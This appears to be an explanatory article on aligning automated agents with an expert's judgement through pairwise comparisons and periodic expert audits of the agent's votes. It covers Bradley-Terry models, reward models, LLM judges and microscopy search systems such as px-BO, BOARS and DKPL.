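# Aligning AI agents with expert judgement by letting experts correct the agent's comparisons

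## What does it mean to correct an agent's comparisons?

An expert can often tell which of two results is better without being able to write down the rule behind the choice. An automated system can learn from a record of such choices and then make similar ones itself, while the expert occasionally reviews its decisions and reverses the wrong ones.

A microscopist is studying a thin film of lead titanate, a ferroelectric material, meaning it has a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can flip. At each point on the film, the instrument sweeps a voltage up and down and records the response, which traces a loop. She wants loops with a large area and little noise. She compares two noisy loops. The left one is slightly larger, but the right one's repeated traces lie closer together, and she prefers it. She can't say how much area she would give up for a given drop in noise. The obvious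 formula, the area of the loop, leaves out noise. Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026), in *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation*, compared searches guided by this formula with searches guided by a person's preferences, using measurements of this kind. On one dataset, the formula led to a clearly noisier loop. On a second, the two searches ended in similar places and the difference was slight. They judged the loops by eye, which is hard to avoid without a formula for that judgement.

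The microscopist is the expert, whose judgement sets the standard. Her choice is a comparison, or vote, which records that one of two items is better than the other. The agent is the automated system that makes comparisons in her place, and it may be anything from a small statistical model to a large language model. A vote is an expert vote or an agent vote, depending on who made it. In an audit, the expert inspects votes the agent has already made. If she finds one that went to the wrong loop, she can overturn it without giving a reason, so that "left beats right" becomes "right beats left". The agent then retrains on the amended record.

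The correction rate is the share of audited agent votes that the expert overturns, so five out of twenty is 25%. Faithfulness is how closely the agent's comparisons match those the expert would make unaided. The correction rate can fall without the agent becoming more faithful, because the expert may approve a bad vote. Faithfulness refers to unaided comparisons because an audit shows the expert the agent's answer before she has formed her own, and seeing a suggested answer tends to pull a person's judgement towards it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

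### From votes to utilities

One vote about two loops says nothing, by itself, about a third. To get from a record of votes to predictions, the agent needs a model of preference, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item a number, its utility, and makes the chance that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their utilities:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

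Suppose the right loop has a utility of 2.10 and the left a utility of 1.00. The gap is 1.10, exp(−1.10) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is 0.75, so the model predicts that the right loop will win three votes in four. A gap of zero gives 0.50 and a gap of 2.20 gives 0.90. The formula uses only gaps, so adding ten to every utility changes none of these probabilities, and a utility is meaningful only relative to another. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 and called the numbers "playing strengths". Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952.

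The formula assumes a strong form of consistency. If A beats B at odds of three to one, and B beats C at three to one, then A must beat C at nine to one, even if nobody has compared A with C. This assumption lets an agent vote on pairs the expert has not seen, but it can be wrong. If an expert prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities will reproduce her choices.

Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded votes most probable. With two items, if the right loop has won three votes out of four and p is its chance of winning any one of them, the probability of that record is proportional to p³(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.75, which again corresponds to a gap of 1.10. With many items, the gaps constrain one another and there is in general no closed formula, so a computer starts from arbitrary values and improves them in steps. Zermelo's procedure works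 with each item's strength, exp(u). It divides the number of votes the item has won by the number the current strengths predict, then multiplies the item's strength by that ratio. If an item has won six votes where the model predicted four, its strength is multiplied by 1.5. The steps repeat until the strengths settle. Newman rearranged the same equation to reach the same answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster.

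The procedure fails when an item has won every vote, because any increase in its utility makes the record more probable and the best-fitting value is therefore infinite. Newman explains that a finite solution exists only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, which is often not the case in a short record. His solution is a prior, an assumption made before any votes come in, that each item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and one. This has the same effect as giving each item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. With the prior, a single vote for the right loop over the left produces a utility gap of about 1.06 and a predicted chance of 0.74 that the right loop is preferred, instead of certainty.

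### Reward models, LLM judges and Bayesian optimisation

A table of fitted utilities covers only the items already in the record, but a reward model computes a utility from an item's content, so it can score items that nobody has compared. In work on language models, the item is usually an answer to a prompt. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers in which somebody preferred one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the penalty for each pair as −log P, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the person made. If the model scores the preferred answer 1.10 above the other, the penalty is 0.29; if 1.10 below, it is 1.39. Training lowers the average penalty. The finished reward model can then score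 a language model's answers during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which pushes the language model towards higher scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey with the same title as Lambert's book, describe the reward model as a statistical estimate of a hidden utility from noisy choices.

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to read two items and name the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. It is useful before the expert has cast any votes because it doesn't need to be fitted to them, but its standard of "better" then comes only from its training and instructions. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites early work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. It also notes that the order of the two answers can sway the verdict and that judges favour text they wrote themselves. High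 agreement can overstate how good a judge is, since two people tossing coins would agree on about half of all pairs. Across 21 models, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that raw agreement exceeded agreement corrected for chance by 33 to 41 percentage points. It also found that judges that gave the same verdict on repeated runs often had a severe bias towards one position, which is possible because a judge that always picks the first answer also gives the same verdict every time.

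Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing which experiment to run next, suited to problems where time or money allows only a few. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts the outcome at each untried setting and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the setting with the highest score is tried next. One common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a result would exceed the best so far, counting a shortfall as zero. Suppose the best result is 1.0. A setting with a prediction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of about 0.0004. A setting with a lower prediction, 0.8, but a standard deviation of 0.5 has a better chance of a large gain, so it scores about 0.115 and is tried first. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning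 from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes the preferential form of the method, which doesn't need measured outcomes. A person says only which of two outcomes is better, and the model infers the utility behind the answers. The paper gives the example of tuning a car's suspension, where a passenger can tell which ride is more comfortable but cannot supply a cost function for comfort.

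### From human labels to mixtures

The modern line of work on language models descends from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Human contractors made every comparison. They watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. A reward model fitted to their choices then trained the system, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that people stop making mistakes once the gap between two options is wide enough, so Christiano and colleagues amended it to assume that one answer in ten was random. This caps the predicted probability of picking the better clip at 0.95, however large the gap. The reward model already stood in for people, since it scored far more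 behaviour than anyone watched, but nobody reviewed its comparisons and reversed them. Instead, people compared new pairs of clips, and the researchers refitted the model to their answers.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) then replaced human labels for harmfulness with labels from a language model given a short list of written principles. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue, and reported comparable performance. A general-purpose model has plenty of information to draw on for these tasks, so the result does not automatically carry over to a microscopist's judgement of loops.

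Later papers combined human and AI votes, but they differ in what the human does. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every pair, used a reward model to find the labels most likely to be wrong, and sent a selection of those pairs to people for correction. *CropReward* (2026), a study of how to crop photographs, used human votes for all final labels on its 106,995 pairs and used the agreement among five AI judges only to decide how many people should look at each pair. Those people never saw the AI votes, so they could not anchor on them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a set of human labels and a set of AI labels and corrects statistically for the AI judge's bias, which worked better than pooling the two sets. Xu and colleagues' procedure is the closest of these to correction as defined above, along with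 px-BO, Biswas and colleagues' microscopy system, in which an expert periodically audits the agent's votes.

### Labour against faithfulness

All of these arrangements trade expert labour against faithfulness, and the trade is easiest to see at its ends.

At one end, the expert makes every vote. The record is then as faithful to her judgement as her own consistency allows, but voting leaves her little time for anything else. According to Lambert, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Automating a microscope also loses much of its point if the microscope must wait for a person after each measurement, so Biswas and colleagues rule out human adjustment in every round.

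At the other end, the agent makes every vote and nobody checks. This takes almost no labour once the agent is running, but the errors that remain are hard to remove. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is the reverse. Suppose an expert slips at random on one vote in five, and an agent always votes for the larger loop, however noisy it is. If each votes a hundred times on a pair in which the smaller loop is better, the expert's majority will almost certainly be right, and the agent will be wrong every time. *ABC-Align* (2026) argues more generally that more labels from the same source do not average out systematic errors, and that removing them takes some external anchor. Liu and colleagues observe that many systems keep some human supervision for this purpose.

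Filtering the agent's votes by its own confidence only partly helps. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, kept an AI preference label for training only when three AI votes were unanimous. Four human annotators then examined 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the rejected ones. Where the annotators reached a consensus, it matched 77.4% of the kept labels and 57.9% of the rejected ones. The sample is small, but more than a fifth of these kept labels still went against the human consensus, and the unanimity filter could not identify which ones.

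## Why ask for comparisons instead of scores, rules or instructions?

Instead of comparing loops, the microscopist could score each one out of ten, write a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached, such as two points if the repeated traces overlap), or explain in plain language what she is looking for. Using any of these instead of a comparison would give the agent some extra information but lose some too.

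Unlike a comparison, a score describes one loop on its own, but the expert's scale tends to drift. A loop she scores as a seven in the morning, before she has seen a really clean one, may be a five to her by the afternoon. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, had 360 people steer software towards a text summary or a photo edit they liked, using one of six kinds of feedback. People who rated one result at a time went through more rounds than people who compared two. The two groups also used different optimisation software, so drifting scales may not fully explain the difference. Ou and colleagues recommend a hybrid in which people rank several results and space them out to show how far apart they are.

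Language models also reuse the same few scores, which produces ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an LLM judge that scored answers one at a time gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared the two answers directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. Among pairs where the scores tied but one answer was better, the direct comparisons were 78.5% accurate.

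### Rubrics against comparisons

A rubric limits drift by fixing the criteria in advance, and it shows where each point came from, but it leaves out anything its author did not think to write down.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics against comparisons on legal work. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and took 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour, from a collection built by the legal AI company Harvey. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses to each task at three levels. Its prompt set six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance) all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". On each task, a lawyer either scored three responses against an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs, then switched method for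 the next task. They collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

Yang and colleagues then checked how well each method recovered the intended order of excellent, good and intermediate. For each task, they pooled the judgements, ranked the three levels and calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the intended order. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match, 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. The average over the tasks was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score. Both methods needed the same number of judgements because three responses make three pairs. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so whether comparisons still saved time would depend on how many pairs the lawyers could skip.

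For single judgements, the difference is much smaller. Comparisons favoured the higher-level response 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half. Pooling judgements widens the gap. If 17 people judge a pair independently and each has a 66.9% chance of being right, their majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each has a 54.2% chance. An expert who trains an agent alone will usually judge a pair once, so the single-judgement figures are the relevant ones for her.

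The intended order also comes from the prompts, not from any lawyer, so the study does not measure faithfulness to an expert's own view. All six qualities rise and fall together, whereas a real memo can be thorough but unclear, and tacit judgement should matter most when weighing one quality against another. The order also nearly coincides with length, because the higher-level response was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after the researchers had replaced the weaker response with a new version longer than the excellent one. The excellent response won 70.3% of these pairs before the change and 43.7% after it. If being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about 13 of the original 20 points above chance, which is half of the 26.7-point drop. Some of this effect may be legitimate, since a longer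 memo can contain more useful analysis.

When comparing responses, lawyers with at least 20 years' experience recovered the intended order least well, at 55.7%. They may have been less attentive, or their idea of a good memo may have differed from the one in the prompts. Responses from two different levels also earned the same rubric points on about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion checks, so more discriminating rubrics might have done better. The study is good evidence that comparisons are quick and pick up differences that these rubrics missed, but weaker evidence that comparisons capture legal quality.

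### Instructions against past choices

An instruction is looser than a rubric because the expert says what matters in her own words and leaves the agent to apply it. This works only if she can put her preferences into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) measured how well people do this. Each of the 267 participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. With those choices still on screen, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, then made 13 new, similar choices themselves. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted a participant's new choices from the first 13, and another predicted them only from the written instructions.

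The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. A copy that had no information about the participant was right 65% of the time, so both kinds of information helped only a little. Two past choices worked as well as the instructions if they came from the harder questions. The instructions fell short more because of how participants wrote them than because of the limits of language. When Claude wrote the instructions from a participant's 13 choices, the agent was right 73% of the time.

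Instructions did better than choices for 28% of participants and worse for 46%, with the rest tied. Each of the 13 questions is worth 7.7 percentage points, so a single lucky guess could move a person between these groups. The advantage of choices was smaller among people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, and it disappeared among those whose choices fitted expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Many people depart from that theory by taking a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, yet preferring a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller, even though both probabilities have simply been divided by four. Each departure of this sort lowered the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 points and that of the choices by 2.6. It seems that people can state their rule when it is simple, but convey a complicated rule better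 through choices than through instructions.

Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents, 56% of those for whom the choice mattered picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

### Turning sentences into votes

An expert can also give feedback in sentences while the agent learns from comparisons. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a form of Bayesian optimisation. In each round, the system runs a batch of experiments, and a language model writes questions about the results. The decision maker answers freely, perhaps saying that safety matters more than weight once the weight is below some limit. The language model then reads everything the decision maker has said so far and, for pairs of results, labels the one that person would prefer. These labels are agent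 votes. A statistical model fits utilities to them, much as the Bradley-Terry model does, and an acquisition function chooses the next batch. One sentence can produce dozens of votes, including votes on results that the decision maker never mentioned.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried a version without votes, in which the language model gave each result a utility between 0 and 1. Across ten test problems, including car design and indoor climate, this version found worse solutions and was less reliable at identifying the best result so far. Comparisons therefore worked better than scores even though no human made them, which is consistent with the tied scores of LLM judges.

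In the same tests, one message per round could match or beat 8 to 16 direct comparisons per round. The advantage was largest in the first rounds and shrank as votes accumulated. But the decision maker was a language model with a written description of the correct utility function, so it could always explain the preferences it was given. The microscopist can't explain hers, and neither could many of Ellis and Huang's participants, so a human expert's message is probably worth fewer than 8 to 16 comparisons.

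### What a comparison leaves out

A vote carries little information. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference label as "a single bit of information", but a vote carries that much only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the agent already gives one loop a 90% chance of winning, the expected information is 0.47 bits. Ten loops can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and 21 votes can distinguish only 2.1 million, so sorting them takes at least 22 votes in the worst case. Close contests need even more votes because people's answers vary. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) puts the number needed to separate two nearly equal chatbots in the thousands.

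A vote also doesn't include the expert's reason. Suppose the loop that a microscopist prefers is less noisy, more symmetrical and recorded nearer the edge of the film. Any of these differences could explain her vote, so an agent could learn to favour loops recorded near the edge even if she chose for another reason. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested a way for people to correct such inferences directly. After each choice, the system displayed the inference it was about to make, for example that the person likes emotional movies, and the person could keep or remove it. On moral dilemmas, this raised the accuracy of predictions by 4.5 percentage points over learning from the choices alone. On movies it made no significant difference, although a version that let people adjust the strength of each inference gained 2.6 points. The corrections helped most when there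 were few choices to learn from. People also preferred the profile of their movie tastes that included their keep-or-remove corrections, even though it predicted their choices no better, so an expert's approval of a stated reason is weak evidence that the reason is right.

A vote also doesn't record how much the difference matters. Suppose one version of a chatbot fixes a serious factual error in one answer, and another version improves the style of a different answer. Each wins one comparison, so the votes don't show which improvement is worth more. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can reliably find the version people like best from such votes alone. The Bradley-Terry model turns win rates into gaps in utility, but these may not match how much people care, since a person can choose the better style every time and still care little about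 it. To measure how much people care, Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for an answer.

Finally, an expert who can only pick the better of two items cannot reject both. People often do so when given the option. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 17.0% of votes between two chatbot answers were "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties. Even with that option, the ratings may not reflect a rejection. *CoArena* (2026), a system for rating AI agents, stores "both unacceptable" as a separate label but counts it as a tie in the ratings, because it expresses no preference between the two. Utilities from comparisons are only relative, so a batch of useless loops can get the same utilities as a batch of excellent ones. The microscopist could get around this by including a loop that is barely good enough and comparing the others with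 it.

### When a sentence corrects faster

An expert can correct the agent faster with a rule or a written instruction when its errors share a cause that she can name. Suppose an electrical spike inflates the area of one loop in ten, and the agent keeps voting for those loops. The microscopist could overturn the votes one by one and let the agent infer what they have in common, or she could tell it never to prefer a loop with a spike. That instruction decides every pair with one spiked loop and one clean one, which is about 18% of random pairs.

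More detailed feedback can greatly reduce the number of tries a learner needs. Opening a four-digit combination lock may take 10,000 tries if you hear only "right" or "wrong" after each one, but at most ten if you hear which digits are wrong. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves more generally that, in some settings, learning from language is exponentially more efficient than learning from rewards alone.

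Asking for sentences instead of comparisons also makes sense when each vote is tiring. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave around them. Spoken or written comments took about six minutes and a questionnaire about four. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 votes, and participants had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. This study is close to the worst case for comparisons, because the method could not infer the answer for one pair from the answers for others.

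An LLM judge can use an expert's sentence directly, but a small statistical model needs a language model to translate it, as in *LILO*. An expert's rule is useful to an LLM judge. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did better with rubrics written by people than with their own, and that extra computation did not eliminate the difference.

However, a written rule is riskier than a vote, because a mistaken rule can misdirect the agent on every pair it covers instead of just one. Ellis and Huang's results suggest that people often misdescribe what they want. Before adopting the spike rule, the agent can easily check it against the expert's earlier votes by counting how many the rule would have reversed. If there are several, she should look at those pairs again before deciding whether the votes or the rule were wrong.

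## How does the loop of agent votes and expert corrections work?

px-BO, the microscopy system in which an expert periodically audits the agent's votes, searches a film that the microscope has already imaged. The image shows the film's structure at every point, but not how each point responds to a voltage. Sweeping the voltage at every point would take many hours, so px-BO has to choose a few dozen points to measure. Its name is short for proxy-modelled Bayesian optimisation. The "proxy" is a set of utilities learned from votes, which takes the place of a formula for a good loop.

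The microscope first measures a loop at each of ten random points, and the expert votes on 20 of the 45 possible pairs of loops. px-BO fits a Bradley-Terry model to her votes to give each loop a utility. It then adds one measurement and three votes in each round.

### One round, step by step

Each round begins by choosing where to measure. px-BO uses a Gaussian process as the statistical model for Bayesian optimisation. The model assumes that two points have similar utilities if the small image patches around them are similar. On real films, the developers used deep kernel learning, in which a neural network reduces each patch to a few numbers for the Gaussian process and the two are trained together. An acquisition function then picks the next point, and the microscope measures the loop there.

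px-BO has no formula for scoring the new loop, as it would if the aim were simply a large area, so it uses votes. It pairs the new loop with the current best, which is the loop with the highest utility so far, and with two earlier loops picked at random. In one version of the system the expert casts these three votes, and in the other the agent does.

The agent is the same Bradley-Terry model, which has no utility yet for the new loop. The Gaussian process has a prediction for the new point, but it made it from the image, before the microscope measured the loop. px-BO instead finds the previously measured sample most similar to the new one. It uses structural similarity, a standard image-processing measure that is highest when two images match in brightness, contrast and pattern. The agent then votes as if the new loop had that sample's utility.

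Suppose the new loop is number 15 and its closest match is loop 4, which has a utility of 0.60. The agent puts 0.60 into the Bradley-Terry formula against each of the three opponents:

| Opponent | Opponent's utility | Chance that loop 15 wins | Agent vote | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 7 (current best) | 1.70 | 25% | Loop 7 | Loop 15 |
| Loop 2 (random) | −0.50 | 75% | Loop 15 | Loop 15 |
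| Loop 9 (random) | 0.20 | 60% | Loop 15 | Loop 15 |

The last column includes a correction. Every few rounds, px-BO pauses for the expert to check all the agent votes she has not yet seen. She looks at the real measurement of loop 15, not its stand-in. Loop 15 has the same outline as loop 4, but its repeated traces lie much closer together, and she prefers it to loop 7. She enters the serial number of the wrong vote, and px-BO reverses it. She approves the other two votes by leaving them off the list.

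Loop 15 now has three wins and no losses. px-BO refits the Bradley-Terry model to the amended record and recalculates every utility. Loop 15 will probably replace loop 7 as the current best. In the next round, the Gaussian process will predict higher utilities for points whose patches resemble the one around loop 15.

If the expert audits every five rounds, the list holds 15 votes, these three plus twelve from the previous four rounds. px-BO adds agent votes to the record as soon as the agent casts them, so a wrong vote in the first round of a batch can influence the choice of the next four measurements before the expert sees it. Overturning the vote corrects the record but can't undo those measurements.

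The published algorithm could confuse anyone who rebuilds it, because its steps put the stand-in's label in each vote where one would expect the new loop's. The votes must still count for the new loop, since px-BO then calculates a utility for it. If a program assigned them to the stand-in, the expert's correction would change the utility of a loop she wasn't looking at.

### What the agent cannot see

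Structural similarity compares two measurements as a whole, without accounting for what the expert cares about. In the example, loops 4 and 15 matched in outline but differed in noise, so the agent missed the one difference that mattered to her. More votes would improve the estimate of loop 4's utility, but loop 4 would still be the wrong stand-in for loop 15.

The stand-in also limits how strongly the agent can favour a new loop. Because the stand-in is one of the loops already measured, its utility cannot be higher than that of the current best. The agent therefore never gives a new loop more than an even chance against the current best, and it gives an even chance only when the stand-in is the current best or has the same utility. Its votes can show that a new loop resembles the best one, but not that it is better than every earlier loop, so px-BO relies on the expert for that judgement.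 The developers report that corrections jumped in some audits, and they attribute the jumps to the discovery of unusual loops or of loops with better features. The limit on the agent's votes would produce such jumps.

They also show the agent preferring a new simulated image to the best one so far, and take this as a sign that it had learned from the corrections. Under the rule above, the agent could have voted this way only if a tie went to the new image or if its voting involved some chance. A model that calculated a utility from the loop itself, as a reward model does from a piece of text, would not have this limit, but training it would probably take more votes than one microscopist wants to cast.

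### What the searches found

The developers first tried px-BO on a problem where they could write the criteria down. A ferroelectric film divides into domains, regions in which the polarisation points the same way, separated by boundaries called domain walls. The developers trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate images from a short list of numbers, on microscope images of lead titanate. By varying one of those numbers, they produced a series of images in which a wall shifts and bends. A good image had to contain only one wall, near the centre and fairly straight. They scored each image numerically on these criteria and afterwards checked the searches against the scores.

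Each search began with ten images and 20 expert votes, then ran for 20 rounds, adding 60 votes. The expert cast all 60 in one search, while in the other the agent cast them and the expert audited after every twelve. Both searches concentrated on the high-scoring part of the series and settled on similar images, slightly away from the image with the top score. The developers judged the images from the searches better than the top-scoring one because the walls in them were less noisy.

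But noise is not one of the three criteria. The expert may have noticed something the written criteria missed, which is the reason for using votes. Or the developers may have found a reason to like the result after seeing it. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. The problem was also easy, with only one number to vary and 30 images examined by the end, so even a mediocre agent might have got close to the right value.

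The harder tests used two datasets of loops from lead titanate films. Each search again began with ten starting points and 20 expert votes, followed by 50 rounds and 150 more votes. The expert either cast all 150 or audited the agent after every 15, overturning between 16% and 25% of its votes on average. On both datasets, the mixed search ended close to where the all-expert search did. Both searches ended well away from the point with the largest area on the first dataset and near it on the second.

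In these runs, handing the votes to an audited agent did not lead the search to a different place. It is harder to say how much the audits contributed, because the developers report no search in which the agent voted unchecked. The expert cast the first 20 votes in every case, and these may have been enough to point the Gaussian process towards the right part of the film. Running the agent without audits from the same ten points would test this without new measurements.

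The practical speed of px-BO is still unknown because it looked up each loop in a dataset of existing measurements instead of operating a microscope. No instrument stood idle while the expert worked through an audit, and the sample could not drift or degrade during that time. The developers plan to connect the system to a microscope.

The evidence that the two kinds of voting agree is stronger than the evidence that the votes led to a better loop than the formula did, clearly better on the first dataset and slightly better on the second. The developers report no blind test in which microscopists chose between the final loops without knowing which search had found each one. Such a test would be short, since each dataset yields only a few final loops, and it could include experts who had cast none of the votes. The comparison is also lopsided. The search guided by votes followed a person who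 dislikes noise, and the formula doesn't account for noise, so it would be surprising if the votes had not led to the cleaner loop.

### Would a better formula have done as well?

Noise in this kind of measurement is fairly easy to calculate. *Quality-Controlled Active Learning via Gaussian Processes for Robust Structure-Property Learning* (Chowdhury, Narasimha and colleagues, 2026) does so for lead titanate films. At each voltage, the instrument drives the film over a band of frequencies, and a clean response follows the curve of a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The team fitted that curve and recorded R², the share of the variation in the response that the curve accounts for. The measurement's quality score is the average R² over all voltages. A Gaussian process predicted the score at points not yet measured, and the system skipped any point with a predicted score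 below 0.30.

They tested this on 1,225 pairs of image patches and loops, after adding heavy noise to about 30% of the data. The task was to predict a loop from its image patch. With the filter, the final mean squared error on clean loops was 0.0307, compared with 0.0355 for choosing points at random and 0.0394 for a standard active-learning method without the filter. The standard method did worse than random selection because it looked for points where its predictions were poor, and predictions are always poor where the data are mostly noise.

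Chowdhury and colleagues wanted good predictions across the whole film rather than one best loop, so their result doesn't show what would have happened in px-BO's tests. But their score suggests comparing px-BO with a much stronger baseline, a search for the largest area among loops that pass a noise filter. R² measures noise within a frequency sweep. The microscopist was also bothered by the spread between repeated traces, but that is easy to compute too. If such a search found the same loop as the expert, her 20 votes and ten audits would have added very little.

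Someone using a formula of this kind still has to decide how much area a given drop in noise is worth, or where to put the cut-off. The microscopist cannot state this judgement, but she can convey it through her votes. The case for px-BO would be strongest on a sample where different cut-offs lead to different loops and the expert has a firm preference among them.

### BOARS: the expert votes early, then leaves

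px-BO grew out of an earlier system that asks less of the expert. Biswas, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system*, called it BOARS. In *Human in the loop automated experiments in Scanning probe microscope*, one of its developers explains the motivation. An operator who saw something interesting during an automated search had to stop the experiment and turn the finding into a new target function. BOARS lets the operator change the target while the search is running.

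The expert rates loops one at a time as bad (0), good (1) or very good (2). The first loop with a rating above zero becomes the target, and later ones change it. For each, she also chooses a number p between 0 and 1 for how strongly its features should enter the target. The new target is a weighted average:

new target = (a × old target + b × new loop) / (a + b)

Here a is (1 − p) times the sum of her earlier ratings, and b is p times her rating of the new loop. Suppose p is 0.5, the target so far comes from one loop she rated good, and she rates the next one very good. Then a is 0.5 and b is 1, so the new target is one third the old loop and two thirds the new one.

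While the expert is rating loops, a loop's value is its structural similarity to the target plus a reward for a high rating. After each round, BOARS asks whether she is satisfied with the target. Once she says yes, BOARS fixes the target, stops collecting ratings, and searches only for loops that resemble the target. Biswas and colleagues made this switch permanent so that the system would not keep asking her the same question.

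BOARS was tested on two lead titanate samples with 2,500 measured points each, with symmetric loops as the target. The expert rated ten loops, and the system ran 200 rounds without her. Its predicted map of similarity to the target was then scored against the true map by mean squared error. Replacing an ordinary Gaussian process with deep kernel learning reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.050 on the second sample, where the image was a poor guide to the loops. On the first sample, the error hardly changed (0.059 to 0.058). These errors measure how well BOARS found loops like the target, but not whether the target was what the expert wanted.

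Unlike px-BO, BOARS has also run on a working microscope. A search with ten starting points and 100 rounds took less than 30 minutes on a grid of 16,384 points, where measuring every point would have taken 15 to 24 hours. The search was faster mostly because it stopped after 110 points, which any search could do, but the run showed that a person's ratings can steer a real instrument without delaying it much.

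BOARS asks little of the expert, but she can't correct it later. If a kind of loop that she has never seen and would love appears in round 150, it scores badly because it doesn't look like the target, even if it is better in every way she cares about. Averaging is also risky, because if she likes two loops of quite different shapes, their average may resemble neither. px-BO has no target shape, so an audit in round 50 can still put a new loop above all the others.

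### Deep-kernel pairwise learning: the expert makes every comparison

In May 2026, two months after px-BO, *Beyond Scalar Objectives* (Bulanadi, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) presented the opposite approach, deep-kernel pairwise learning (DKPL), in which the expert's comparisons guide the search and no agent votes in her place. The team included all three developers of px-BO.

Like px-BO, DKPL uses a neural network to reduce each image patch to a few numbers, but its Gaussian process learns directly from the comparisons. px-BO first turns votes into utilities with a Bradley-Terry model, then fits a Gaussian process to the utilities as if they were measurements, so a utility based on three votes can appear as certain as one based on thirty. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *DKPL*, a summary of the method, each round selects two new points with an acquisition function that adds a bonus for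 uncertainty to the predicted utility. The expert compares the two results with each other and with the current best. She can also call two results equally good, or mark her preference as weak, moderate or strong, with weak preferences counting for less. In px-BO's audit, she can only keep or reverse a vote, so a near-tie counts as a full win for one side.

Bulanadi and colleagues first tested DKPL on a dataset with a known answer, where it picked out informative regions and recovered physically meaningful structures. Scripps AI Enablement identifies this as a lead titanate dataset of the same type as px-BO's. Bulanadi and colleagues then tested DKPL on domain walls in two other materials. In bismuth ferrite, it distinguished walls with high and low characteristic angles. In erbium manganite, it found walls where the polarisation on both sides points towards the boundary and walls where it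 points away. An expert can recognise such differences in an image, but they are hard to capture in a formula beforehand. DKPL still represents the expert's preference as one number per point, but its advance is that it learns that number, so nobody has to define it.

With DKPL, the expert makes three comparisons a round, so a 50-round search would take 150 comparisons. That is as many as px-BO's all-expert version, although DKPL would measure twice as many new points. The microscope also can't move to its next point until she answers. But she judges each new result before any agent has given an opinion on it, so she isn't anchored by a suggested answer, and no agent judges in her place and misses a feature she would have noticed.

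## What does one overturned comparison change?

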